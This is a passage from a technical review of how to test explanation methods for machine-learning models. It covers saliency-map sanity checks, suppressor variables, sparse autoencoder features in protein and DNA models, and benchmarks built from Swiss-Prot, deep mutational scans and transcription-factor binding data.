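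Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of a trained network. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps however many layers they randomised. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test image stayed visible, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map of a randomised network for that of a trained one.

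A saliency method may fail a sanity check partly because of the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. There, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the check, because its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The check should therefore use data similar to the data the method will be applied to.

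Two recent papers apply the same idea to SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model then described each feature and used the description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated it. In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. But the deeper layers of the trained networks had features that responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random networks still responded to only one or a few.

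Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. In some versions, they set either the feature directions or the patterns that trigger the features to random values and froze them. In another, they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs. The last version could still learn something, since each direction could turn by about 37 degrees. Even so, these scores can't show that an SAE has found the features the network uses.

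The experiments used text models, but the same control is easy to apply to biological models. For example, the share of SAE features in scGPT or Geneformer that match known biological annotations is much more informative when compared with the same share from a randomised copy of the model.

Passing a randomisation check proves only that the explanation depends in some way on the model's weights, so even a map with its pixels systematically scrambled would pass. In the hospital example, the check would expose a method that highlights the corner mark because the mark has sharp edges. A method that passed would still need the deletion test, and neither test would show whether the mark had anything to do with the infection.

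### Data with a planted mechanism

Researchers can check an explanation against the real mechanism only if they know that mechanism. In biology they rarely do, so they create data using a mechanism they choose.

For example, a chemist could label molecules "active" if they contain a nitro group, which is one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. Those three atoms are then the correct explanation of every positive label, and the benchmark can measure how well a method ranks them above the rest. But if most of the molecules with a nitro group also contained a benzene ring, the model could learn to predict the label from the ring instead. An explanation faithful to the model would highlight the ring and score poorly. The chemist should therefore make benzene rings equally common in both classes, and remove the nitro group from some test molecules to confirm that the prediction changes.

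A subtler difficulty comes from suppressor variables. These carry no information about the answer on their own but help the model to clean up another input. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. Suppose it is 10 in healthy men and 6 in healthy women, and a disease adds 3. A reading of 9 then means disease in a woman but not in a man, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. If s is the disease signal and b the baseline for the patient's sex, the model receives

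x₁ = s + b and x₂ = b

and recovers the signal as s = x₁ − x₂. It gives sex as much weight as the marker. A doctor who saw those weights might conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, which in this example is false.

In their experiment, Wilming and colleagues put the class signal on the left side of the images. They added a disturbance that overlapped the signal in the upper left and also covered the upper right, where there was no signal. A classifier could use the upper right to subtract the disturbance. Even for classifiers with nearly perfect accuracy, LIME, SHAP and several other methods gave the upper right considerable importance. LIME's global maps reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 for finding informative pixels, while methods that also accounted for how the pixels vary together in the training data came close to 1. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of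 Suppressor Variables*, Wilming et al. (2023) derived the effect analytically for a two-feature problem and found that keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't usually remove it.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that deletion tests have the same weakness. Deleting a suppressor makes the predictions worse, so a map that highlights it scores better on the test. They argue that an important feature must at least be statistically associated with the answer, and that methods which highlight suppressors are unreliable for discovery or for finding shortcuts.

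However, I would count sex as a correct answer for anyone debugging a model, because the model's predictions do depend on it.

 

A planted dataset therefore needs two answer keys, one listing the features the model uses, to test faithfulness, and one listing the features linked to the answer, to test biological correctness. The second test is still lenient. An explanation that highlights the corner mark would pass, because the mark is associated with infection in the hospital's data.

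Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs. They built artificial network activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on it. All four reconstructed the activity fairly well, explaining about 71% of its variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Like the ESMC SAE, it allows a fixed number of active features at a time. Such an SAE would tend to miss rare biological mechanisms.

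The hospital could paste artificial patches into clean scans, print the corner mark on a random half of the scans, and train a new network to detect the patches. A method that still highlighted the mark would be suspect. A method that found the patches would have shown that it can find patches of this kind in the new network, but it might not work on the original scanner model. Planted data is therefore better for ruling out methods than for approving them. Haufe and colleagues accept that it gives only partial validation, since it can't reproduce every complication of real data.

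### Equally accurate models that use different signals

The hospital's two classifiers can be used to test an explanation method. They have the same AUROC but rely on different features, so a faithful method must give different maps for them on the same scan. If it highlights the corner for both, it is responding to a conspicuous part of the image, regardless of how the model uses it.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, using three training sets. They stamped a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of all the images in the second, and on none in the third. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.90, respectively, on test images watermarked in the same proportions as their training images. When the first group was tested on images where the watermark no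 longer indicated the class, its AUROC fell to 0.79. Unlike the other two groups, it had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut.

Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the watermarked area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative during training accounted for at most 3%. An edge detector gave similar pictures.

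Some of the importance that the maps assign to the watermark may be faithful to the networks. A watermark can change the output of a network trained without watermarks, and a network that has learned to ignore watermarks may have to subtract their effect, as the blood-marker model subtracts the baseline. But neither effect would explain why the maps are so similar for networks that depend on the watermark and networks that don't. A statistician who found the scanner model's shortcut with one of these methods might also have wrongly reported it in the patch model.

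The design needs independent proof that the models differ. Scans without the mark from a second hospital would provide it, because the patch model should stay near 0.90 on them while the scanner model should fall to about 0.50. The design also covers only the signals that somebody thought to build in, which are usually cruder than real shortcuts.

### Measuring incremental value

The designs so far test the explanation against the model or against a planted answer. A biologist with real data may have neither, and may simply want to know whether the explanation contains anything about the disease that simpler information doesn't. The incremental-value test measures this as

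ΔAUROC = AUROC(baselines + explanation) − AUROC(baselines)

The team turns each explanation into a number, such as the share of importance that falls in the corner of the scan. It then trains two simple predictors of the same kind, one on the baselines alone and one on the baselines plus this number, and compares them on unseen patients.

Suppose that age alone predicts the infection with an AUROC of 0.60, and that adding the corner score, which is the scanner model's explanation, raises this by 0.32 to 0.92. The hospital's records also show which machine took each scan. A baseline of age and machine already reaches 0.92, and the corner score adds nothing to it. Adding the area that the patch model's map highlights, which is that model's explanation, raises the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.98, assuming that age, machine and patches are independent among patients with the same diagnosis.

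A gain in this test shows that the explanation does more than repeat the baselines. The test covers only the baselines the team thought of, so a shortcut that nobody recorded will look like new biology. Gains are also hard to compare between studies, since a baseline of 0.98 leaves little room for improvement. The gain needs its own confidence interval. Kendiukhov applied this test to single-cell models and found that attention between genes added nothing to single-gene scores.

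The baselines in the example don't include the patch model's own prediction, so the gain of 0.06 includes whatever the model contributed. If the team added that prediction, the highlighted area might contribute nothing further, because the model has already used the patches. The map might still help a radiologist find a patch she had missed, but only a trial with radiologists could measure that. ΔAUROC also doesn't test faithfulness, because an unfaithful map of the scanner model would score well too if it happened to show the patches.

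### Whether high accuracy certifies an explanation

Some would say most of this is unnecessary for a very accurate model. They would argue that a model that predicts well on unseen data must have learned something real about the world, so an account of what it learned should also describe something real.

The argument is partly right about poor models, and Murdoch and colleagues agree that information from a model that fits badly is unlikely to be accurate. They add that it may still be useful, provided somebody checks it externally, for instance with another experiment. But the argument assumes that the unseen data lacks the shortcut, whereas unseen scans from the same hospital have the same corner marks. It also assumes that the method describes the model faithfully, which the model's accuracy can't guarantee. Guided backpropagation, for example, produced nearly the same maps for accurate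 and ruined networks.

A stronger version requires the model to be accurate at many hospitals with different machines. This is good practice because it would expose the scanner model, but it wouldn't help with the blood marker. A model that subtracts the marker's baseline for each sex would be accurate at every hospital, and a faithful explanation of it would still give weight to sex, which has no connection with the disease.

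Accuracy is also an unsafe way to choose which model to explain. Clark and colleagues trained three groups of networks on images of cats and dogs, and the group that had learned the watermark had the highest AUROC on its own kind of test images.

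## Building a test on protein function

Proteins are well suited to a benchmark because curators have recorded which residues do what in many of them. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProtKB, marks active sites, binding sites, motifs and domains (stretches of a protein that fold as a unit and often have their own function). A tester can compare an explanation with these records instead of planting a mechanism. But the records have gaps, and a method can score well by finding only what biologists already know, so the benchmark also needs harder tasks.

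### Four tasks from easiest to hardest

| Task | Answer key | Measure | Simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover known functional residues | Swiss-Prot sites and domains, or the Eukaryotic Linear Motif (ELM) database | F1 or AUROC over residues | Type of amino acid, conservation scores, a probe on the raw embedding |
| Restore hidden annotations | Swiss-Prot labels that the tester has removed | Correct labels restored at a fixed error rate | Sequence alignment with BLASTp, searches for known motifs |
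| Predict function from few labelled examples | Laboratory measurements of mutated proteins | Rank correlation with the measurements | A probe on the raw embedding, the model's own output probabilities |
| Name a function that no database records | A new experiment | Share of proposals that the experiment confirms | Biologists using alignment and predicted structures |

A conservation score measures how little a position has changed across related proteins. Important residues tend to change slowly, so ranking residues by conservation alone finds many active sites. Protein language models learn conservation well. *From conservation scores to language models*, a 2026 review of tools that predict the effects of mutations, cites a test in which embeddings from the model ProtT5 predicted conservation almost as well as methods that align related sequences (0.596 versus 0.608, where 0 is chance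 and 1 is perfect). An explanation that highlights an active site may therefore reflect only that the site is conserved.

The raw embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to represent each residue. An SAE computes its features from that list, so it can only make the information already in it easier to read, or easier to use when there are few training examples. Comparing the SAE's results with those of a probe on the raw embedding shows how much of a result depended on the SAE.

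### Recovering known functional residues

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, tested SAE features from ESM-2, an older model related to ESMC. They used a version with 8 million parameters and six layers, each of which represents a residue by 320 numbers, or neurons. They trained an SAE for each layer to convert the 320 numbers into 10,240 features. They then drew 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot and turned the annotations into 433 concepts, such as a type of binding site or domain, that each residue either has or lacks.

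To compare a feature with a concept, they scaled the feature's strength to between 0 and 1 and called the feature active when its strength was above a threshold. They tried five thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1. A feature counted as aligned with a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 in both halves of the sample.

At most 2,548 features in a layer passed this test, compared with 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons up to 15. *From conservation scores to language models* gives 2,309 features for what appears to be the same analysis, but the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. The lower number may come from the version that *Nature Methods* published in 2025, and the difference doesn't affect the comparison much.

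The counts exaggerate the difference because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The 2,548 features are 25% of the SAE's total, and the 46 neurons are 14% of the layer's. The number of concepts covered is a fairer measure, although the SAE still had 32 times as many chances to match each concept. Single neurons are also a weak baseline. If ESM-2 spreads a concept over ten neurons, none of them will match it, but a linear probe on all 320 could still find it easily. A benchmark should train one such probe for each concept and score it on the same proteins.

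As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on the result. No feature matched a biological concept, so the biological matches in the original model depended on what ESM-2 had learned. Hundreds of features still matched single amino acids, because a shuffled network still passes on information about its input sequence, which an SAE can recover. This is a better result than Heap and colleagues got with text models, where automated scores often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

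*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the method to a much larger version of ESM-2, with 3 billion parameters, on which the structure predictor ESMFold is built. It uses nested SAEs, which learn broad features first and finer ones within a larger dictionary. A tester can also check these SAEs by replacing the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and seeing whether ESMFold still predicts the same fold.

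### What the domain-adjusted F1 rewards

InterPLM uses a modified F1 because features are often much narrower than the concepts in Swiss-Prot. One feature is active at two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It never fired outside the recombinase domain in the 45 test examples, so its precision was perfect. But it marked only two of the domain's hundreds of residues, so its recall was 0.011 and its standard F1 was about 0.02.

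Simon and Zou considered this too harsh, and changed the recall so that it counts domains instead of residues:

precision = correctly marked residues / all marked residues

recall = domains with at least one correctly marked residue / all domains

The recombinase feature marks two residues in every domain, so its recall rises to 1.0, and so does its F1.

The adjustment makes sense for detecting that a protein contains a recombinase domain, but it is less suitable for locating the domain. Suppose the domain has 180 residues. A feature that marks one residue in each domain and nothing else has an adjusted F1 of 1.0. A second feature that marks all 180 residues and another 60 beyond the domain's edge has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.86. The second feature ranks lower, although a biologist who wants to cut the domain out and study it would learn far more from that feature.

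The adjusted score also penalizes false positives only lightly. If a feature marks part of every domain, its F1 exceeds 0.5 whenever its precision exceeds one third, so it can count as aligned with a concept even when almost two thirds of the residues it marks lie outside that concept. As a result, some labels are too narrow. Simon and Zou describe three features that all matched the same concept, the barrel of a family of bacterial transport proteins. One, with an F1 of 0.998, was specific to that family. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, responded to barrel-shaped proteins in general.

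A benchmark can keep the adjusted F1 if it also reports recall over residues. It should include a simple baseline that marks the most conserved residue in each stretch of the protein. For a concept that covers one residue at a time, such as a catalytic histidine, the recall used in the adjusted F1 is the same as recall over residues.

### Choosing the best of thousands of features

InterPLM compares 10,240 features with 433 concepts at five thresholds. This makes about 22 million comparisons per layer, so some features will match a concept by chance. Requiring each match to hold in a second set of proteins removes most of the chance matches.

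Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, faced the same problem with 40,960 features. Their SAE has an extra training term that encourages nearby residues to activate the same features, because motifs usually span several neighbouring residues. They compared every feature with every motif in ELM and reported the best-matching feature for each motif. They left out motifs with fewer than 20 annotated residues, because with so many features, one might match a small motif by chance. Across the remaining 270 motifs, the median AUROC of the best match was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE.

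Luck alone could produce a high score. In a rough calculation that replaces the features with 40,960 columns of random numbers, the column that best picks out a motif would typically have an AUROC of about 0.76 for a motif with 20 residues and about 0.94 for one with five. Real features are zero at most residues, which makes lucky matches rarer, but neighbouring residues often share the same activity, which makes them more common. Each score should therefore be compared with the best matches found after repeatedly shuffling the motif labels among similar stretches of protein. The difference between the two SAEs is easier to trust than either score, because choosing the best feature inflated both.

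A real match can also be uninteresting if the feature mostly detects position in the protein. One MotifAE feature matched 17 motifs, all at the end of the protein chain. Over the 25 motifs that occur only there, it had a median AUROC of 0.97. A rule that scores residues higher the closer they are to the end would also do very well on these motifs. The feature does carry some information beyond position, because it was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif at the end but only 39% of randomly chosen proteins. Measuring how much requires using the position rule as a baseline.

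### Restoring annotations hidden from the method

Simon and Zou noticed that some of their features' apparent errors were missing labels in Swiss-Prot. One feature marks a position in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. Only one of the proteins that highly activated this feature lacked the Nudix label, and that protein's sequence around the position closely resembled those of the labelled proteins. InterPro, a database that combines several automatic searches for known domains and motifs, lists a Nudix motif for this protein.

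Standard scoring counts it as an error when a feature correctly identifies a motif that the database is missing. In a hypothetical example, a feature marks a motif in 100 proteins, but Swiss-Prot records the motif in only 60 of them, so the feature's measured precision is 0.60. If curators examine the other 40 and find the motif in 30, the real precision is 0.90. A second feature that marks only the 60 recorded proteins would score 1.00 but wouldn't help curators find missing annotations.

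Researchers can't assume that every error is a missing label either, because then no feature could ever be wrong. A fair procedure would take a random sample of the apparent errors, mix them with apparent errors from BLASTp or a motif search, and have curators judge them without knowing which method produced them. The source of the curators' evidence also matters, because an InterPro entry confirms that the motif is there but means that an existing tool had already found it without an SAE.

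Hiding known labels avoids part of the problem, since the tester knows the hidden ones are correct. For the Nudix box, the tester could remove the label from a fifth of the proteins that have it, choose the best feature using the rest, and measure how many of the hidden labels the feature recovers. The tester would also need to remove the word "Nudix" from any description of those proteins that a person or language model will read. This design measures recall well but still can't measure precision reliably, because nobody knows how many of the unlabelled proteins lack the motif.

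Related proteins make the task look easier than it is. When a protein with a hidden label is nearly identical to one with a known label, BLASTp can find the match and copy the label in a fraction of a second. *From conservation scores to language models* recommends grouping proteins by similarity, for example putting all sequences that are more than 50% alike in one group, and assigning whole groups to either training or testing. It cites work by Grimm and colleagues, who found that some predictors of harmful mutations did much worse once no gene appeared in both sets. InterPLM divides a random sample of Swiss-Prot into two halves, so many test proteins have a close relative in the half used to choose the features.

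The same problem affects the enzyme study by Hu and colleagues. They balanced their split by enzyme subclass but not by similarity, and sorted the test proteins by how many three-letter fragments each shared with the training set. BLASTp's first five answers included the correct subclass for 92.6% of the proteins in the least similar group that had any match. So most of these proteins still had a recognisable relative in the training set.

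### Predicting function from few labelled examples

Laboratories often have only a few dozen measurements of a protein they want to improve. If SAE features isolate what matters about a protein, a predictor trained on them should need fewer examples than one trained on the raw embedding.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) tested this with six deep mutational scans, experiments that measure thousands of mutated versions of a protein. For each scan, they adapted a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 to relatives of the protein and trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the adapted model. They then fitted the same kind of linear probe to the SAE features, the raw embedding and the model's output scores for each amino acid. They trained each probe on 8, 24, 96 or 384 variants, numbers that fit the plates laboratories use.

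The scores below are Spearman correlations, which measure how well the predictions rank unseen variants. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each probe had 24 randomly chosen variants for training and validation.

| Protein and measured property | SAE features | Raw embedding | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green fluorescent protein, brightness | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Protein G domain, binding (first scan) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
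| Protein G domain, binding (second scan) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| PSD95 domain, yeast growth | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| GRB2 domain, yeast growth | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| ParD3 antitoxin, growth | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The SAE features lead the raw embedding by 0.03 on average. Two thirds of that lead comes from the fluorescent protein, where the output scores beat both. With 384 variants, the average lead shrinks to less than 0.01.

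Tsui and colleagues also set harder tests, such as predicting the effects of mutations at positions absent from the training data, or of variants with more mutations than any in the training data. Over all tests and sample sizes, the SAE features scored higher than the raw embedding in 58% of comparisons. For randomly chosen variants the figure was 67%, or 16 of 24, but in three of those 16 the two scores are the same after rounding. For new positions and larger numbers of mutations, it was 69%. The SAE features failed where ESM-2 failed, for example when the probe was trained only on variants worse than the natural protein and then used to rank better ones.

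The study then used the probes to design new variants. Strengthening the most predictive SAE features produced the best variant in five of the six scans. However, a neural network trained on the scan data scored most of the designs, and the designs based on the raw embedding came from a different search procedure. In the second protein G scan, which had a real measurement for every possible variant, the best SAE design scored 3.89, the best random design 3.61, and the best design based on the raw embedding 1.69. Because the raw-embedding search did worse than random mutation, it is too weak a baseline to show what the SAE contributed.

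In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) trained ESM-2 to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, small antibody fragments, lose their shape. They used 522 nanobodies for training and 147 for testing. A probe on SAE features was as accurate as one on the dense embedding, and the SAE features could be read individually.

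The enzyme study by Hu and colleagues has no probe on the raw ESMC embedding, so it can't show whether the SAE features improve on it. Its machine-learning baseline counts three-letter fragments of the sequence and identifies 57.3% of the subclasses, well below the SAE features. But almost any reasonable use of such a large model's embedding would probably beat fragment counts. The comparison with BLASTp is more informative. For the 123 test proteins without a BLASTp match, the correct subclass was among the top five predictions from the SAE features 62.1% of the time. Using BLASTp where it finds a match and the SAE features elsewhere would put the correct subclass in the top five for about 90% of all test proteins, the same as the best SAE predictor achieves alone.

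Some of these figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Hu and colleagues report that the simpler SAE predictor ranked the correct answer in its top five for 88.5% of the test proteins. They also report its accuracy in six groups of increasing similarity to the training set, but these accuracies average about 70% when weighted by the stated group sizes.

Together, the studies suggest that SAE features predict function about as well as the raw embedding, with a small advantage in some low-data cases. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) note that SAEs tend to do worse than supervised methods such as linear probes. The case for using SAEs on proteins therefore depends mostly on whether people can use the individual features.

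Some tests use the features without training a predictor. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* counts the positions at which a mutation silences a feature tied to a known concept, such as an ATP binding site. Proteins had lost more function in laboratory scans when the mutation silenced the feature at more positions. The natural baseline is ESM-2's own estimate of how improbable the mutation is, which also needs no laboratory data and competes well with trained predictors.

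### Features tied to known concepts by design

Researchers can also assign concepts to features before training an SAE, rather than searching for matches afterwards. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reserves one feature for each concept on a list and leaves the rest free for anything else. During training, a small predictor learns from annotated proteins to predict whether each concept is present. The reserved feature must point in the same direction as the predictor, though its strength can adapt. If the predictor predicts that a concept is present, the training procedure raises the feature to at least the average strength of the free ones, because otherwise the SAE tends not to use it. A term in the training objective also encodes known relations between concepts, such as one function being a special case of another.

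This removes the element of chance in choosing among thousands of features, and Liu and colleagues report that the reserved features match their concepts better than the features of ordinary SAEs. This is expected, because each reserved feature is essentially a linear probe built into the SAE. The fair comparison is with a separate probe trained on the same annotations. The reserved features also inherit any errors and gaps in the annotations, and any new biology would have to come from the free features.

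van Eck, Gogishvili and colleagues (2025), in *PLM-eXplain*, split the embedding into two parts. One part has 34 numbers with fixed meanings: the 20 amino acids, 11 types of local structure, how exposed the residue is, how strongly it avoids water and whether it is aromatic. The other part holds whatever else the model knows. An opposing network tries to read the 34 properties from this second part, and training penalises the embedding whenever it succeeds.

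On three problems, including predicting whether a protein sits in a membrane and whether it tends to clump, the split embedding performed about as well as the original embedding and better than the 34 properties alone. The predictions therefore relied partly on the unnamed numbers, and an explanation that mentions only the named properties is incomplete. The separation is also imperfect. At the setting with the best reconstruction, the unnamed numbers still contained some information about the known properties, and stronger penalties removed more of it but made the reconstruction worse. Even so, a benchmark can use this design to measure how much accuracy a predictor loses when it may use only the named part.

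### Naming features automatically

Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features in InterPLM. To describe the others, Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of 1,200 features, they gave it a table of proteins with their Swiss-Prot records, the feature's highest activity in each protein, and the residues where it was active. Claude wrote a description and a one-sentence summary, then used the description to predict how active the feature would be in other proteins, given their records but not the feature's activity. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72, so for a typical feature the predictions accounted for about half of the variation.

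This score is easier to achieve than it sounds. Claude had to predict only the peak activity in each protein, so a description could still do well if it named the right protein family but the wrong residues. Claude could also read the test proteins' Swiss-Prot records, which often name the family. The test set was chosen to include many proteins that activated the feature strongly. Most proteins in a random sample would hardly activate it, so the correlation could be very different. It would help to add two controls, one in which Claude gets the description of a different feature and one in which it gets no description.

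The accuracy of a feature's description was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (correlation 0.11). Simon and Zou take this as a sign that Claude can describe features that have no annotation. The accuracy score may also partly reflect how easily Claude recognises certain protein families.

Jedryszek and Crook, like Paulo and Belrose, separate the quality of a feature from the language model's skill at describing it. They also warn that a fluent description can be false, such as one that attributes a feature to a motif at the end of the chain when the feature is also active at the beginning. They therefore tested coherence and truth separately, on an SAE trained on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures.

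For coherence, they used Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, with stretches of protein instead of text and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of a person as the judge. A feature passed if the judge found the intruder at least half the time, and 17 of 141 did. But a simple rule based only on which amino acids the feature had marked did slightly better than the judge. It was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the judge and 20% for guessing. With the rule in place of the judge, 16 of the 17 features still passed. So the judge had mostly confirmed that these features respond to one amino acid in particular, and InterPLM also found features of this kind in a network with shuffled weights. Intruders with the same amino acid as the other stretches would make a better test.

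The judge can also fail for technical reasons. An early version cut answers off after 16 tokens (pieces of words) and scored 17% on features known to mark a single amino acid. Raising the limit to 512 tokens increased the score to 97%. Any benchmark that uses a language model as a judge should include easy cases like these to check that the judge works at all.

To test whether the descriptions were true, Jedryszek and Crook divided each one into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its context. For example, in the description "active at histidines and cysteines that hold zinc", the claim about context is true if the histidines and cysteines that the feature marks hold zinc more often than other histidines and cysteines do. Comparing them with all residues wouldn't test this claim, because histidines and cysteines hold zinc more often than most residues anyway. All 17 claims about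 amino acids passed, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context did. Some of the others had too little data to be sure.

The successes included a feature for a histidine in the HRD motif, which occurs in the active site of many kinases. The feature detected 9 of the 23 HRD motifs in the data and marked that histidine 114 times more often than expected for histidines in general. Another feature narrowly failed the odd-one-out test, but its description as a zinc-binding feature was correct. A benchmark that checked descriptions only for features that passed the odd-one-out test would have excluded it.

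These results come from one layer of one model, and the researchers matched descriptions to Swiss-Prot categories by hand. A sensible next step would be to apply the same two-part check to the few ESMC features that matter most to Hu and colleagues' predictions.

### Naming a function that no database records

Every test against Swiss-Prot rewards features that match known biology. A feature that detects an unknown motif scores no better than one that detects nothing, because neither matches a Swiss-Prot concept. The benchmark can also influence which features researchers end up with. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer and kept the one whose best features matched the Swiss-Prot concepts most closely. This makes sense for cataloguing known biology, but it might discard an SAE with more unfamiliar features.

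One way to imitate novelty is to withhold a whole category. Hu and colleagues removed each of 60 enzyme subclasses in turn, trained a classifier on the others, and used it to assign the removed proteins to one of the seven main enzyme classes. Its accuracy was 47.7% with SAE features and 26.6% with three-letter fragments. They put chance at 14.3%, but always answering "hydrolase" would be right for about 23% of their benchmark. Accuracy ranged from 68.3% for hydrolases to 22.6% for isomerases, enzymes that rearrange a molecule without adding or removing atoms. The task is much easier than naming a new function, because the answer is one of seven known classes. ESMC's training data also almost certainly included sequences like these.

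The same study lists 169,859 groups of uncharacterised proteins that might be enzymes. Its counts for the seven classes add up to only 24,567, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. More importantly for a benchmark, the list came from searching the names of known protein domains for words such as "hydrolase" and "kinase". The SAE features were not used to choose the candidates, so confirming some of them in the laboratory would not be evidence for the features.

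Other studies do derive hypotheses from features. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE features of protein models as a way to generate hypotheses about mechanisms. In InterPLM, Simon and Zou use a feature to propose where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, based on one protein whose binding sites are known. They note that this needs further validation. Murakami and colleagues identified residues that might stabilise nanobodies and supported some of these predictions with physics simulations. Such simulations are stronger evidence than a database match, but they can still be wrong about the real molecule.

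A proper test would start with proteins of unknown function and a fixed number of laboratory assays. One set of proposed functions would come from SAE features, a second from a probe on the same model's raw embedding, and a third from biologists using alignment, neighbouring genes and predicted structures. The laboratory would test all the proposals without knowing which method produced each one, or the organisers would wait for other groups' results, as the CAFA challenge does for function prediction. The test should include proteins like YciO, for which a feature that detects the family signature would lead to a wrong proposal.

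## Testing explanations in genomics: binding sites and gene networks

Genomics benchmarks can take their answers from large experiments, whereas protein benchmarks depend heavily on curators' annotations. ChIP-seq, for example, pulls a transcription factor out of cells along with the DNA attached to it, and sequencing that DNA shows roughly where in the genome the factor binds. In a CRISPR screen, researchers repress or activate genes one at a time and measure how the expression of other genes changes. They can then check whether an explanation of a DNA model highlights the real binding site, or whether an explanation of a single-cell model picks out the genes that respond.

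Published results on both tasks are mostly disappointing, but partly because of the tests themselves. On both, an uninformative explanation often scores neither 0 nor 0.5.

### How genomics papers check their explanations

Zhou and colleagues, who found so few laboratory experiments in their survey, also found that 86% of the 3,575 papers used only one interpretability method. Most papers presented one to three examples in which the explanation matched known biology, and the researchers typically didn't say whether they had looked at others.

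A language model, gemini-3-flash-preview, extracted these facts from the full texts and then reread each paper to correct its own answers. One of the researchers checked 100 random papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the model's answers. Agreement was lowest, at 96%, on how each paper had validated its explanations. The check provides little evidence that the 2.81% figure for papers with laboratory experiments is accurate, because a sample of 100 would contain only about three such papers and the model's 4% error rate on validation is larger than the figure itself.

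The percentages also cover every paper returned by a search of abstracts for terms such as "feature importance" and "attention mechanism", so a paper that mentions interpretability only in passing counts as one without laboratory tests. Even if the true share were several times higher, laboratory tests would still be rare.

### Five transcription factors as stress tests

Zhou and colleagues followed the survey with an audit. They trained three DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, or NTv3) to distinguish stretches of DNA that a transcription factor binds from stretches that it doesn't, and held out chromosome 9 for testing. They explained each model with integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME, DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the given input with its activity on a reference input, and the categorical Jacobian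 measures how a change at one position affects the model's predictions at all the others.

The tests used five transcription factors, chosen for differences in their motifs and binding sites. CTCF and MAX were positive controls, because their motifs give a strong signal that any valid method should find. SP1 binds in DNA rich in G and C, and TBP in DNA rich in A and T, so a model might recognise their sites from the composition of the sequence rather than the motif. GATA1 has a short and variable motif, which tests how precisely a method can locate a site.

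The methods often disagreed. Zhou and colleagues compared how the methods ranked all positions by importance, and the average correlation between two methods ranged from −0.021 (integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian) to 0.373 (in silico mutagenesis and LIME). Comparing the full rankings is a strict test, because most positions in a sequence have nothing to do with binding and the methods may order them arbitrarily.

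Comparing the 20 most important positions from each method is fairer. This comparison uses the Jaccard index, the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the highest average, 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that index share about 13 positions, although Zhou and colleagues read it as agreement on fewer than half. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a preprint that re-examines the audit, Han and Kim (2026) calculate that two random lists would have an index of only 0.02.

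Zhou and colleagues compared the explanations with binding sites from UniBind, a database that locates the sites by combining ChIP-seq results with each factor's known motif. For a site L letters long, the tester finds the L-letter window with the highest total importance. The overlap score is the share of the site that this window covers. For example, if the site occupies positions 251 to 260 and the window runs from 255 to 264, the window covers six of the ten letters and the score is 0.6.

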